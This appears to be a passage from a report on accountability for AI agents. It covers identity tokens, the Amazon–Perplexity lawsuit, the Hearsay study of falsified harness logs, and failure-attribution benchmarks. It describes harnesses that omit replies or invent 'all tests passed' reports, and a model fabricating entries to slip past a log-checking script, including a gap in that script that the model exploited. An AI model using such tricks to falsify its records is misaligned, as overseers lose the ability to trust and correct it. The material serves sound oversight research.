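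Narrow grants require more approvals. Biometric Update reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, has warned about consent exhaustion, in which people receive so many requests that they stop considering them. A manager who approves 50 small purchases a day may approve the wrong one without reading it. One grant for a month's supplies would interrupt the manager less often, but an agent that went wrong could spend the whole monthly budget.

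If an agent goes wrong, its owner can ask the authorization server to revoke the token. How soon this takes effect depends on how services check tokens. In an offline check, the service verifies the authorization server's signature and reads the expiry time without contacting that server. Revocation doesn't change the signature or the expiry time, so the token still looks valid until it expires.

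Suppose the purchasing agent receives a one-hour token at 10:00 and starts placing an order every two minutes. The manager notices and revokes the token at 10:10. A shop that checks tokens offline will still accept about 25 more orders before the token expires at 11:00. In the worst case, the manager revokes the token just after the agent receives it, and the agent can keep acting for almost the full hour.

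The alternative is introspection, in which the service checks the token with the authorization server. If the shop does this for every order, it will refuse the next order after 10:10. The table compares the options for 1,000 agents that each make 600 requests an hour.

| Method | Longest delay after revocation | Messages to the server per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, checked offline | Almost 60 minutes | 1,000 |
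| Five-minute tokens, checked offline | Almost 5 minutes | 12,000 |
| Introspection for every request | Until the next request | About 600,000 |

Introspection also makes every service depend on the authorization server. If the server goes down, services must either refuse all agents or accept tokens they can't check.

A fourth option is for the authorization server to notify services when it revokes a token. The draft requires a service to stop accepting a token once it is informed of the revocation, even if the token hasn't expired. But services don't have to subscribe to these notices, and one that checks tokens offline and hasn't subscribed would accept the revoked token until it expired.

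Delays can also add up. Some agents can request tokens without a person approving each request. Suppose the office stops renewing such an agent's identity credential, which also lasts an hour, but does not tell the shop's authorization server. The agent could use the credential in its last minute to get a new one-hour token, and so keep ordering for almost two hours after the office decided to stop it. To prevent this, the office has to cancel the credential and the tokens together.

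Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions and spams several websites while its user isn't watching. One site can cancel the agent's API token, but the agent can keep running and move on to other sites. If every site receives the same ID, their complaints all reach the deployer, which can investigate the agent and shut it down. This fails if the deployer ignores the complaints or if the agent has no deployer.

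### Agents that run on their owner's computer

A service receives an agent's ID only if the software that sends the agent's requests includes it. A company that hosts an agent controls that software, but people who run agents on their own hardware can delete the ID or never request one.

Users who are willing to identify their agents need a way to obtain an ID that services will trust. Without one, they would have to move to a commercial deployer or lose access to services that require IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use for secure connections. Such a service would help these users, but it would not make anyone else identify their agents.

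Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, describes how a company can separate an engineer's activity in Amazon's cloud from that of an AI agent on the engineer's laptop. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex pass a session number to the tools they start, and the company can add that number to the cloud's audit log. An investigator could then trace a missing folder of data to one agent session. The method works because these agents usually don't try to hide, but an engineer could make an agent's work look like their own by removing the session number.

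A service can refuse requests without an ID, but an agent using an ordinary browser may look like a human customer. Chan and colleagues suggest slowing down visitors who have no ID and fail a test for being human, although software is getting better at passing such tests. They advise against completely shutting out agents without IDs, and would consider requiring IDs mainly for consequential actions such as making large payments and contacting people. A bank can insist on an ID more easily than a news site can, because it already checks who its customers are.

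### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

An American court case is testing whether a website can force an agent to identify itself. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an assistant that can shop. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a short text naming the program. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity decided not to use a string that would have told Amazon when the assistant was active and let Amazon block it.

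Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of, among other things, failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

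In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order within days and overturned it on 4 August. It held that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers. The user's browser had contacted Amazon, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

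The decision leaves open whether an agent must identify itself. The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it and did not rule out other claims against Perplexity. It noted that Amazon could regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms could require customers to use only agents that identify themselves, but Amazon would have to enforce the rule against its own customers or find another legal claim against the developer.

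The ruling also depends on how Comet works. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, commented alongside McCarthy's article that courts may now examine exactly what an agent's provider does. At some undefined point, the provider rather than the user would become legally responsible for the access.

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, alleging that Perplexity misled the appeals court and that the company's own servers contradicted its account. On 1 December, a federal judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

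In September, Amazon also used technical means to block Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. The block shows that a website can sometimes recognise an agent that carries no ID, but recognising each product takes separate effort, and a mistake could lock out a human customer.

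Amazon has a reasonable interest in knowing when an agent is shopping. It can see which customer's account placed an order, but it can't tell whether a mistake was the customer's or an agent's unless the agent identifies itself. But disclosure would also make it easy for Amazon to exclude agents that compete with its business. Perplexity argues that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Developers have a reason to keep their agents anonymous as long as websites can turn away any agent that identifies itself.

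### Tracking the person behind an agent

Users may have their own reasons to object to agent IDs. An identifier that contains no personal details can still reveal a lot about a user if many services see it. If an agent uses three websites to look for a job, a flat and treatment for an illness, the websites could use its ID to match their records and learn about all three searches. If one website also knows the user's name, the others can add it to their records.

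Advertisers already track people across websites, but an agent may reveal more about its user than the pages they visit. Flanagan gives the example of an agent told to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, fits a budget and gets its user to a job interview without their employer finding out, although the airline needs only some of this information.

Chan and colleagues warn that companies could use a long-lived ID to influence an agent, for example by steering it toward their own products, and that governments could make deployers reveal who is behind an agent. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia plans to give agents digital identities and that China has announced a unified identity framework for all agents.

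Selective disclosure can protect users by letting each service see only the attributes it needs. The issuer can combine each attribute with a different random number, hash each combination and sign the list of hashes. To prove that it has a spending limit of $2,000, the agent shows the shop the signed list, the limit and the matching random number. The shop hashes the limit and the number together and checks that the result is in the list. The other hashes don't reveal the manager's name or employer, because the shop doesn't know the random numbers used to make them.

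This hides the attributes, but the signed list can itself serve as an identifier. If the agent shows the same list to two shops, the shops can tell that the same agent visited both. The agent therefore needs a new signed list, with a different identifier, for each shop.

Login systems already offer separate identifiers of this kind for people. For an agent, the issuer could calculate

identifier = H(k, agent, service)

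where H is a hash function and k is a secret known only to the issuer. The agent has the same identifier each time it visits one shop, so the shop can still block it after bad behaviour. Another shop sees an unrelated string. The issuer can recalculate both and confirm that they belong to the same agent.

The IETF draft tells services not to expose a user's identity to parties that don't need it, and recommends tokens that services can't read when privacy requires it. But its standard token includes the agent's single identifier, which two services could compare to recognize the same agent. An unreadable token prevents this only if the authorization server withholds the identifier when a service queries it about the token. These queries allow faster revocation, but they also show the server every service the agent visits, giving it a more complete central record of the user's activity.

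According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST has asked whether an agent's identity should be persistent or tied to a particular task. The choice determines who can connect an agent's actions. NIST received about 650 responses to its concept paper and followed it on 27 October 2026 with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

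| Identifier | What services can connect by comparing identifiers | How an investigator connects the actions |
|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | All visits to all of them | Search each service's records for it |
| One for each service | Visits to the same service only | Ask the issuer to match them |
| A new one for each task | Steps in the same task only | Ask the issuer to match every task |

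Separate identifiers protect users less when services share other information. For example, two shops that send parcels to the same address can work out that they have the same customer without an agent's ID.

The protection also slows investigators down. Suppose a scam agent uses 20 telephone services and each receives five complaints about it. With a shared identifier, the services could compare records and find one agent with 100 complaints. With separate identifiers, they would see 20 agents with five complaints each, and a service that acts only after ten complaints would do nothing. The issuer could add up the complaints, but only if the services reported them.

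An investigator would then need the issuer's cooperation, and perhaps a warrant. The issuer must also have kept the secret k. If it destroys k after 30 days to protect its users, an investigator who asks on day 31 may not be able to show that the 20 identifiers belonged to one agent.

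## The Hearsay experiment on whether an agent's own log can be checked

A credential can show which agent placed an order, but the harness's log usually contains the fullest account of how the agent came to place it. If the order for 400 boxes leads to a dispute, the auditor will not have seen it happen and may have only the log to read.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an auditor can find out. They released the experiment in September 2026 and extended it in November. The name comes from the law of evidence, because when only a log's writer can vouch for it, the log is just the writer's word about its own conduct.

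The experiment used five harnesses for coding agents: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Each harness attempted fourteen tasks twice, with at most seven minutes per attempt to find and fix a fault in a program. Eight tasks re-created faults from real production systems, and the other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair problems from open-source projects. The researchers then repeated the runs with models from two other companies.

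| Set of runs | Model | Harnesses | Runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 | Testing people and models as readers of the logs |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 | Testing an automatic check on unfamiliar logs |
| Third | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 | Testing the check with its rules fixed in advance |

The team wrote down its plans and predictions before each experiment and published the failures too. Of 59 predictions about the later experiments, 45 held exactly as written.

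### A false log with a valid hash chain

Dai and colleagues also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including the five harnesses, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI. In all sixteen, the harness alone wrote the log. Thirteen kept nothing designed to let an outsider check the log. The other three kept a log that allowed only additions, but the harness wrote it too.

A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit on the other. The audit covered only frameworks with public code, so it excluded products such as Claude Code. An earlier survey, *Auditable Agents* (2026), had also found little protection, since only two of the approaches it examined had records that would reveal tampering.

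Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider because it is the easiest protection for a framework to add. They then modified aider to write a false log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never produced, with the claim that the agent had rerun all the tests and all had passed.

The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. This was inevitable, because aider computed each fingerprint from whatever it had just written.

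A digital signature would not have helped either. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) points out that someone could swap an agent's model for a cheaper one, or disable a safety filter, and the agent would still produce a correctly signed record. *Auditable Agents* grades log integrity on a four-level scale with signed logs at the top, so aider's false logs could have reached the top level if aider had signed them.

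### What readers noticed

The next test was whether careful readers could do better than the hash chain. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) answered three questions about each log: what steps the agent took, what the fault was and whether the agent fixed it, and whether anyone had altered the log. Panels of human volunteers answered some of these questions on smaller samples.

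Readers also received the output of the failing test from before the run and a list of the changes to the code by the end, neither of which the harness had written.

For the question about alterations, the team removed, added, or edited one entry in each of 115 logs, for example by changing a failed test to a passed one. The models judged the original and altered versions of each log in separate sessions, and no volunteer saw both versions of the same log.

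| Reader | Named the fault from the log | Named the fault from the final code alone | Flagged an altered log | Flagged an unaltered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 17% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 14% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 3% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | Not tested | 37% | 10% |

The logs were clearly useful for finding the fault. The percentages are less certain because they depend on which model grades the answers. The table uses the majority verdict of three grading models. With the strictest model's verdicts alone, the percentages would have been 72% for Claude, 59% for DeepSeek and 49% for Gemini.

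Claude's accuracy also came partly from the two items from outside the harness. With only those items, it named the fault in 64% of runs. When the team replaced the harness's log with an outside recording of the same run, Claude named the fault in 86% of runs, close to the 91% it reached with the log.

Readers were much worse at noticing alterations. Claude did best overall but missed about half of the altered logs. Gemini caught more of them but also flagged about two in five unaltered logs. If an auditor had 1,000 logs, 100 of them altered, then at the rates in the table Claude would flag about 49 altered logs and 47 unaltered ones. Gemini would flag about 85 altered logs and 375 unaltered ones.

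These rates apply to careful forgeries, and clumsier ones would presumably be easier to catch. The team kept improving its alterations until Claude, shown both copies side by side, could no longer reliably tell which was altered. DeepSeek still chose correctly 61% of the time, slightly better than chance.

The models also overestimated how well the logs supported their answers. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and state whether anything besides the agent's own words backed them up. In one log, a tool reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed. Of the two, only the tool's output counts as corroboration.

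Claude classed 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but 69% met a mechanical rule for corroboration. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Even the lower figures overstate corroboration, because the rule accepts tool output that the harness itself had copied into the log.

Claude's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the team asked directly whether the falsified aider logs were faithful, Claude objected to all 14 with the invented paragraph, which described a test run but included no test output. When the team asked only what had happened, Claude quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. The missing replies were harder to detect. Even with the direct question, Claude objected to 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and to 5 of 13 honest logs, a difference too small to be useful.

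### The calls missing from SWE-agent's logs

The unmodified SWE-agent left gaps in its logs. It accepts only one tool call at a time, but GPT-5.5 sometimes sent several in one reply. SWE-agent then rejected the reply and requested a single call. It logged neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log showed no sign that anything was missing.

This or a similar refusal affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The model sent 412 tool calls in those runs, and 37 (9%) are missing from the logs. SWE-agent dropped 21 because they arrived together and 14 because they contained a setting it does not accept. The team could not explain the other two.

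This could mislead an investigator even if no one intended it. For example, if a refused reply contained an attempt to delete a folder, the log would contain no sign of the attempt.

Such gaps were uncommon in the other harnesses. Across the three sets of runs, the team checked 365 unaltered logs and found 33 that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent had written 31 of them and aider the other two. The team found the gaps only because it had kept a separate record of each run.

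### Comparing the log with a second one

That separate record is the remedy Dai and colleagues propose. They add a second writer, which records the same run from outside the harness. A harness can write what it likes in its log, but it has to contact the model to get a reply, and it has to start programs or change files to get any work done. The second writer watches both points:

1. A proxy, a program that relays messages between the harness and the model, keeps a copy of every message.
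2. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works, records every program that starts and every file that changes.
3. Both records go into a ledger that the harness cannot edit. The ledger has a hash chain, and a public service time-stamps its latest entry.
4. After the run, a script divides the harness's log into units, such as one piece of model text, one tool call or one tool output.
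5. The script looks for each ledger unit in the log, and for each log unit in the ledger.

Searching in both directions is necessary because each direction reveals different changes.

| What the harness did | In the ledger | In the harness's log | Which search finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a reply | The reply | Nothing | Ledger to log |
| Invented a test report | Nothing | The report | Log to ledger |
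| Changed "failed" to "passed" | "Failed" | "Passed" | Log to ledger |

The comparison has to be mechanical, because the model readers named the fault no more often when the team gave them the ledger along with the log.

The script found all 28 of aider's false logs. The team then tested it on altered copies of ordinary logs, under conditions increasingly close to a real audit.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
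|---|---|---|
| Primary runs, on which the team developed the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, with new logs | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs of the remaining two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek runs have two false-alarm figures because harnesses legitimately log some things that never pass through the proxy. When a run ends, for example, the harness logs the last tool's output but doesn't send it back to the model, so the script would report that output as invented unless a rule exempted it.

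The team had specified three kinds of exemption before it read these logs. With only those, the script wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. SWE-agent wrote 27 of the 37, and the cause was nearly always the final tool output, which the team had exempted for cline but not for SWE-agent. After the team extended that exemption to two more harnesses and added one for aider, one false alarm remained.

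These additions were reasonable, but anyone who writes exemptions after seeing the false alarms can bring their number close to zero. So 1 in 115 is poor evidence of how the script would perform on new logs.

The GPT-5.5 runs avoid this problem because the team committed every rule and exemption to its files before the first run. The script then raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It reported missing entries in 15 of them, but those entries really were missing from SWE-agent's logs. The true false-alarm rate may still be above zero. If it were 3.5%, a set of 84 independent logs would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty.

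To check that the script didn't avoid false alarms by never flagging anything, the team compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different task. The script flagged all 199.

### Attempts to fool the second writer

The alterations so far came from a program that had no information about the script's rules. Dai and colleagues also gave the rules and the ledger to DeepSeek V4 Pro and asked it to add a fabrication to each of 100 logs without being caught. The script caught all 65 fabrications that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine passage from the same run, because it checked only that the passage was somewhere in the ledger. A harness could exploit this by repeating an early "all tests pass" after a later test had failed.

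A stricter version of the script lets each ledger entry account for only one log entry, except for some tool outputs that harnesses normally store twice. It caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test, but it also raised two false alarms among 21 unaltered cline logs that had previously caused none.

A dishonest harness could also give the model false results. If it changes a failed test to a passed one before the result reaches the model, the proxy copies the false version, and the ledger's record of messages matches the log. The team set up 14 runs of this kind, 11 of which had a failed test to change. The sandbox recorded each test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program finished successfully. These codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

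### Cost and limits of the second writer

The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the team kept every version. The proxy delayed each call to the model by about a millisecond. Neither the extra storage nor the delay seems large enough to explain why no framework has a second writer.

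The experiment covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, all run by a single operator. With agents that work for days, use many outside services or pass tasks to other agents, the second writer would have much more to record and could miss activity in more places.

Changes to the final tool output are particularly hard to detect because that output never returns to the model, so the ledger contains the program's exit code but not the output's text. In the GPT-5.5 runs, one of the two missed alterations changed "failed" to "passed" in such an output. The exit code can reveal that change, but not one unrelated to whether the program succeeded. For example, if a purchasing agent's last tool output confirmed an order for 400 boxes and the harness changed the number to 40, the exit code would be the same.

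A more basic problem is that the operator controls the ledger. The team confined each GPT-5.5 run so that the harness could not edit the ledger and could reach the model only through the proxy. A dishonest operator could still rewrite the log and the ledger so that they match, and detecting this requires a copy that the operator does not hold.

The team retrieved the model supplier's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and they matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the supplier had copies of only 426 of 584 calls. A company that runs agents on its own models would hold both sets of records, so comparing them would prove much less.

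For actions outside the sandbox, the services an agent uses could keep the second copy. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system in which the service signs a receipt for each request. The receipt contains the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response. The service encrypts the receipt so only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log.

In the printer paper case, the manager could reconstruct the order with 40 boxes and with 400, hash both versions and see which one matches the shop's receipt. The agent could not have forged the receipt because it does not have the shop's key. Figuera acknowledges that a service might collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. An action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt.

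*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect when a second writer has lost or deleted an entry. Separate recorders would number every entry on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If entry 18 follows entry 16, an auditor knows that entry 17 is missing. But an action on a channel that nobody watches never receives a number, so it leaves no gap.

### Why an agent's log cannot confirm a claim by itself

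The readers' failure to notice missing replies might seem to be a weakness that better models will overcome. Zhao proved in October 2026 that some omissions are impossible for any reader to detect. The proof concerns a claim that every action of some kind followed a stated policy, and an audit can reach one of three verdicts:

- Supported: the records account for every such action, and each one followed the policy.
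- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither.

A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. In the proof, the audited party writes its own log and may leave things out. Outside writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot change their records.

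An agent's log can be identical for two different histories of the same month. In the first, the agent sent two emails, and a person had approved both. In the second, it sent the same two emails and a third without approval, and left the third out of its log. The claim that a person approved every email is true only in the first history.

A rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict whether or not the third email exists. "Supported" would be wrong if the email exists, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

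Hash chains and signatures do not change this result, because they would be valid in both histories. An outside checkpoint doesn't help either if it covers only the entries the agent submitted. Telling the histories apart requires a record that the agent does not write and that would include the third email.

The proof applies when nothing in the log points to the missing entry. In that case, a stronger model can detect the omission no better than a weak one. Real omissions sometimes leave a trace, such as a later entry that refers to a missing message, and a careful reader may notice it.

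### One claim and five states of evidence

Zhao applies this reasoning to the invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The claim is too vague to check until the firm specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

The checkable version of the claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must fall within a grant that a signed-in person approved beforehand, and the grant must name the recipient and give the attachment's hash. This version is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents at once.

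The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log. The example adds evidence in five states.

| State | Evidence | Verdict on the email | Effect on the claim about March |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings only, which include an approval step | No email to judge | Undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and approval came four seconds before delivery | Followed the policy | Still undecidable, because there are other emails to check |
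| C | The agent logged a click in its chat window, the gateway logged the delivery, and the server's complete log has no matching grant | Broke the policy | Contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable | Does not settle the claim |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth | Does not settle the claim |

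The settings in state A show what the agent could do but don't record its actions. They include an approval step but let the agent write to any address, even though its task involved only one outside lawyer.

A missing grant proves a violation in state C, where the server's log is complete, but not in state D, where the grant might have been in the lost hour.

State E resembles the false logs in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. The agent's log passes its signature and hash-chain checks but has no entry for the fourth email. The agent may have sent the email without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent it.

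The email in state C is easier to attribute because it appears in the agent's own log. An operator has little reason to invent an entry that hurts its own case, so a log can help refute the firm's claim even when it cannot confirm it.

Suppose the gateway delivered 200 such emails in March. The one in state C contradicts the claim, whatever the other records contain and even if some are lost. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match all 200 deliveries to valid grants and show that no email could leave without passing through the gateway. If 199 deliveries matched and the record for the other was lost, the claim would be undecidable.

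The proof makes two simplifying assumptions, that outside records are accurate and that the audited party never invents an action. Aider's false paragraph shows that the second can fail, because a harness can invent entries. That possibility doesn't weaken the conclusion that an agent's log cannot confirm a claim by itself, since a log that may contain invented entries is even less reliable. It matters more for contradictions, which require evidence that the action really happened. Zhao has not yet tried the method on real records. A suitable test would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count how often auditors reached the wrong verdict.

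### What a blockchain adds to an agent's log

In tests, the blockchain-based recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every kind of tampering with existing entries. Zhao's result shows why it cannot detect when the agent never wrote an entry.

If aider had used such a system in its 28 false runs, the invented paragraph would have entered the log like any other text. The blockchain would have held lasting proof that the paragraph was in the log at that time, but no evidence about whether the model had written it. The system would have published no fingerprints for the replies missing from the log.

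Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a fingerprint for each batch of log entries and link it to the previous one. An operator who deletes a whole batch breaks the link, but if an action never reaches the recorder, the batch contains only the other entries and every check succeeds.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* acknowledges that a compromised system could also hide a real message and publish the fingerprint of a harmless substitute. Publication shows only that a record existed by a certain time. Two agents may publish their records in a different order from the events, so the blockchain alone may not show whether an approval came before the action it was meant to permit.

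The proposal includes a monitor that would check the log for missing events, but the monitor needs an independent source to know which events to expect, and that source would be a second writer. Zhao reaches the same conclusion about logs kept by smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

Some of the practical benefits of these systems have little to do with the blockchain. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for one safety check, they got 79 results, only one of them relevant. Searching a log with labelled fields returned only the relevant result. An operator could get the same improvement from a well-organised log without publishing anything.

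A blockchain is more useful for protecting the second writer's records than the agent's. If the mail gateway published regular checkpoints, nobody could later remove the fourth email from its log without leaving evidence. Dai and colleagues get similar protection for their ledger from a public time-stamping service. But an operator who runs the ledger could still falsify an entry before publishing its fingerprint. Exposing that would require a copy held by someone else, such as the model's supplier.

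## Deciding which agent caused a failure, from Who&When to Audita

Even an accurate and complete record may not show which agent caused a failure. Suppose one agent plans an office's purchases, another finds a supplier, a third writes the order and a fourth checks it. If 400 boxes of paper arrive instead of 40, an investigator may have every message the agents exchanged and still have to work out where the error began.

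In 2025, researchers released Who&When, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for identifying which agent was responsible for a failure and at which step it made the decisive mistake. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, of which 126 are short (about 9 steps on average) and 58 are long (about 29). People studied the log of each run and marked the agent and the step. A language model then reads the same log and tries to identify both.

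The decisive mistake is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success, and it may come well before the first visible error. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that was asked which region had the highest infant formula sales in a company's data for early 2024 and wrongly answered "North". A small model that read the log blamed a programming error at step 6. The decisive mistake was at step 2, where the web-browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date, but the wrong date became apparent only at step 11.

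The best early methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%, compared with about 9% for picking a step at random.

### Which later scores are comparable

Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find decisive mistakes. For training, they used two methods to produce more than 2,000 examples of failures with known causes. In failed runs, a language model corrected one step at a time, and the agents redid everything after it, until a correction led to success. In successful runs, the team damaged a step and kept the run if it then failed.

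General-purpose models have since improved. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several 2026 models on Who&When, including Claude Opus 5. The table compares Claude Opus 5 with AgenTracer-8B and with Claude Sonnet 4, one of the general-purpose models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
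|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 41% | 57% | 17% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 70% | 43% | 69% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The figures for Sonnet 4 and AgenTracer-8B are directly comparable because both models read the same runs and were given the correct answer to each task. On the long runs, AgenTracer-8B's lead in finding the step came from just two of the 58 runs. Without the correct answers, Sonnet 4 was slightly better at finding the step in short runs.

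Comparisons with Opus 5 are less precise. The percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a sample of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark, so a single long run changes the score on long runs by almost 4 points.

Even scores on identical runs depend heavily on the set-up. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, on all 184 runs, using the original benchmark's three ways of presenting a log. The model identified the right step in 26% to 34% of runs, about twice the best early result, but was no better than the early methods at identifying the right agent.

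Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step, because one agent may take many steps and a wrong guess at the step can still land on the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was more accurate on agents than on steps.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that incomplete logs cause part of the difficulty. Who&When includes what each agent wrote but not everything it had read, and they judge that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the dataset's failures from such logs. They recorded both inputs and outputs for 220 new failures. With these fuller logs, their best method that only read logs identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With outputs alone, it identified the right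 step in 17%.

These scores are not comparable with the Who&When scores because the failures and the definition of the decisive step are different. The comparison between full and partial records is still fair because it uses the same failures, and it shows how much an audit trail loses if it omits what an agent read.

A model may also have information about a mistake that doesn't appear in its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it read the logs. The classifier found the right step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14%. But the classifier was trained on labelled failures, so part of its success could come from learning where in a run mistakes usually happen.

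A method that only reads a finished log can show that a mistake came before a failure, but not that correcting the mistake would have prevented the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a causal claim needs an experiment in which the investigator restores the agent to an earlier moment, changes only the suspected cause and lets the agent continue. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by rerunning their systems from suspected steps. This raised the share of failures for which they identified the correct step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures.

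*Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then introduces a fault, so the cause of the resulting failure is already known. This produced 12,326 failures with reliable labels, although the introduced faults may differ from those that agents make on their own.

### When there is no single culprit

Better labels don't help if the question has no single answer. Suppose the agent that writes the paper order mistakenly enters 400, and the agent that compares the order with the request lets it through. Under Who&When's definition, the writing agent caused the failure, because correcting the order would have been the earliest way to prevent it. The checking agent is the cause under the definition that Chen and colleagues use, because the mistake was still recoverable until the check failed, though the office would probably want to fix both agents.

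*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement among annotators as useful information, because one failure can have several plausible explanations. Du and Chen found a related problem in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, where an agent with a checking or supervising role stayed silent through the decisive mistake but the label named a different agent.

A warehouse robot that hits a worker shows three ways in which naming one culprit can mislead:

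- **Two sufficient causes:** Planners A and B both order the robot to speed through an aisle, and either order would have caused the collision. If an investigator cancels only A's order, the robot still hits the worker. The same happens with B's order, so testing one at a time seems to clear both.
- **A cause overtaken by another:** A orders the robot into the aisle, but a halt command stops it before it moves. Planner C later sends it in again, and it hits the worker. A gave a dangerous order that had nothing to do with this collision.
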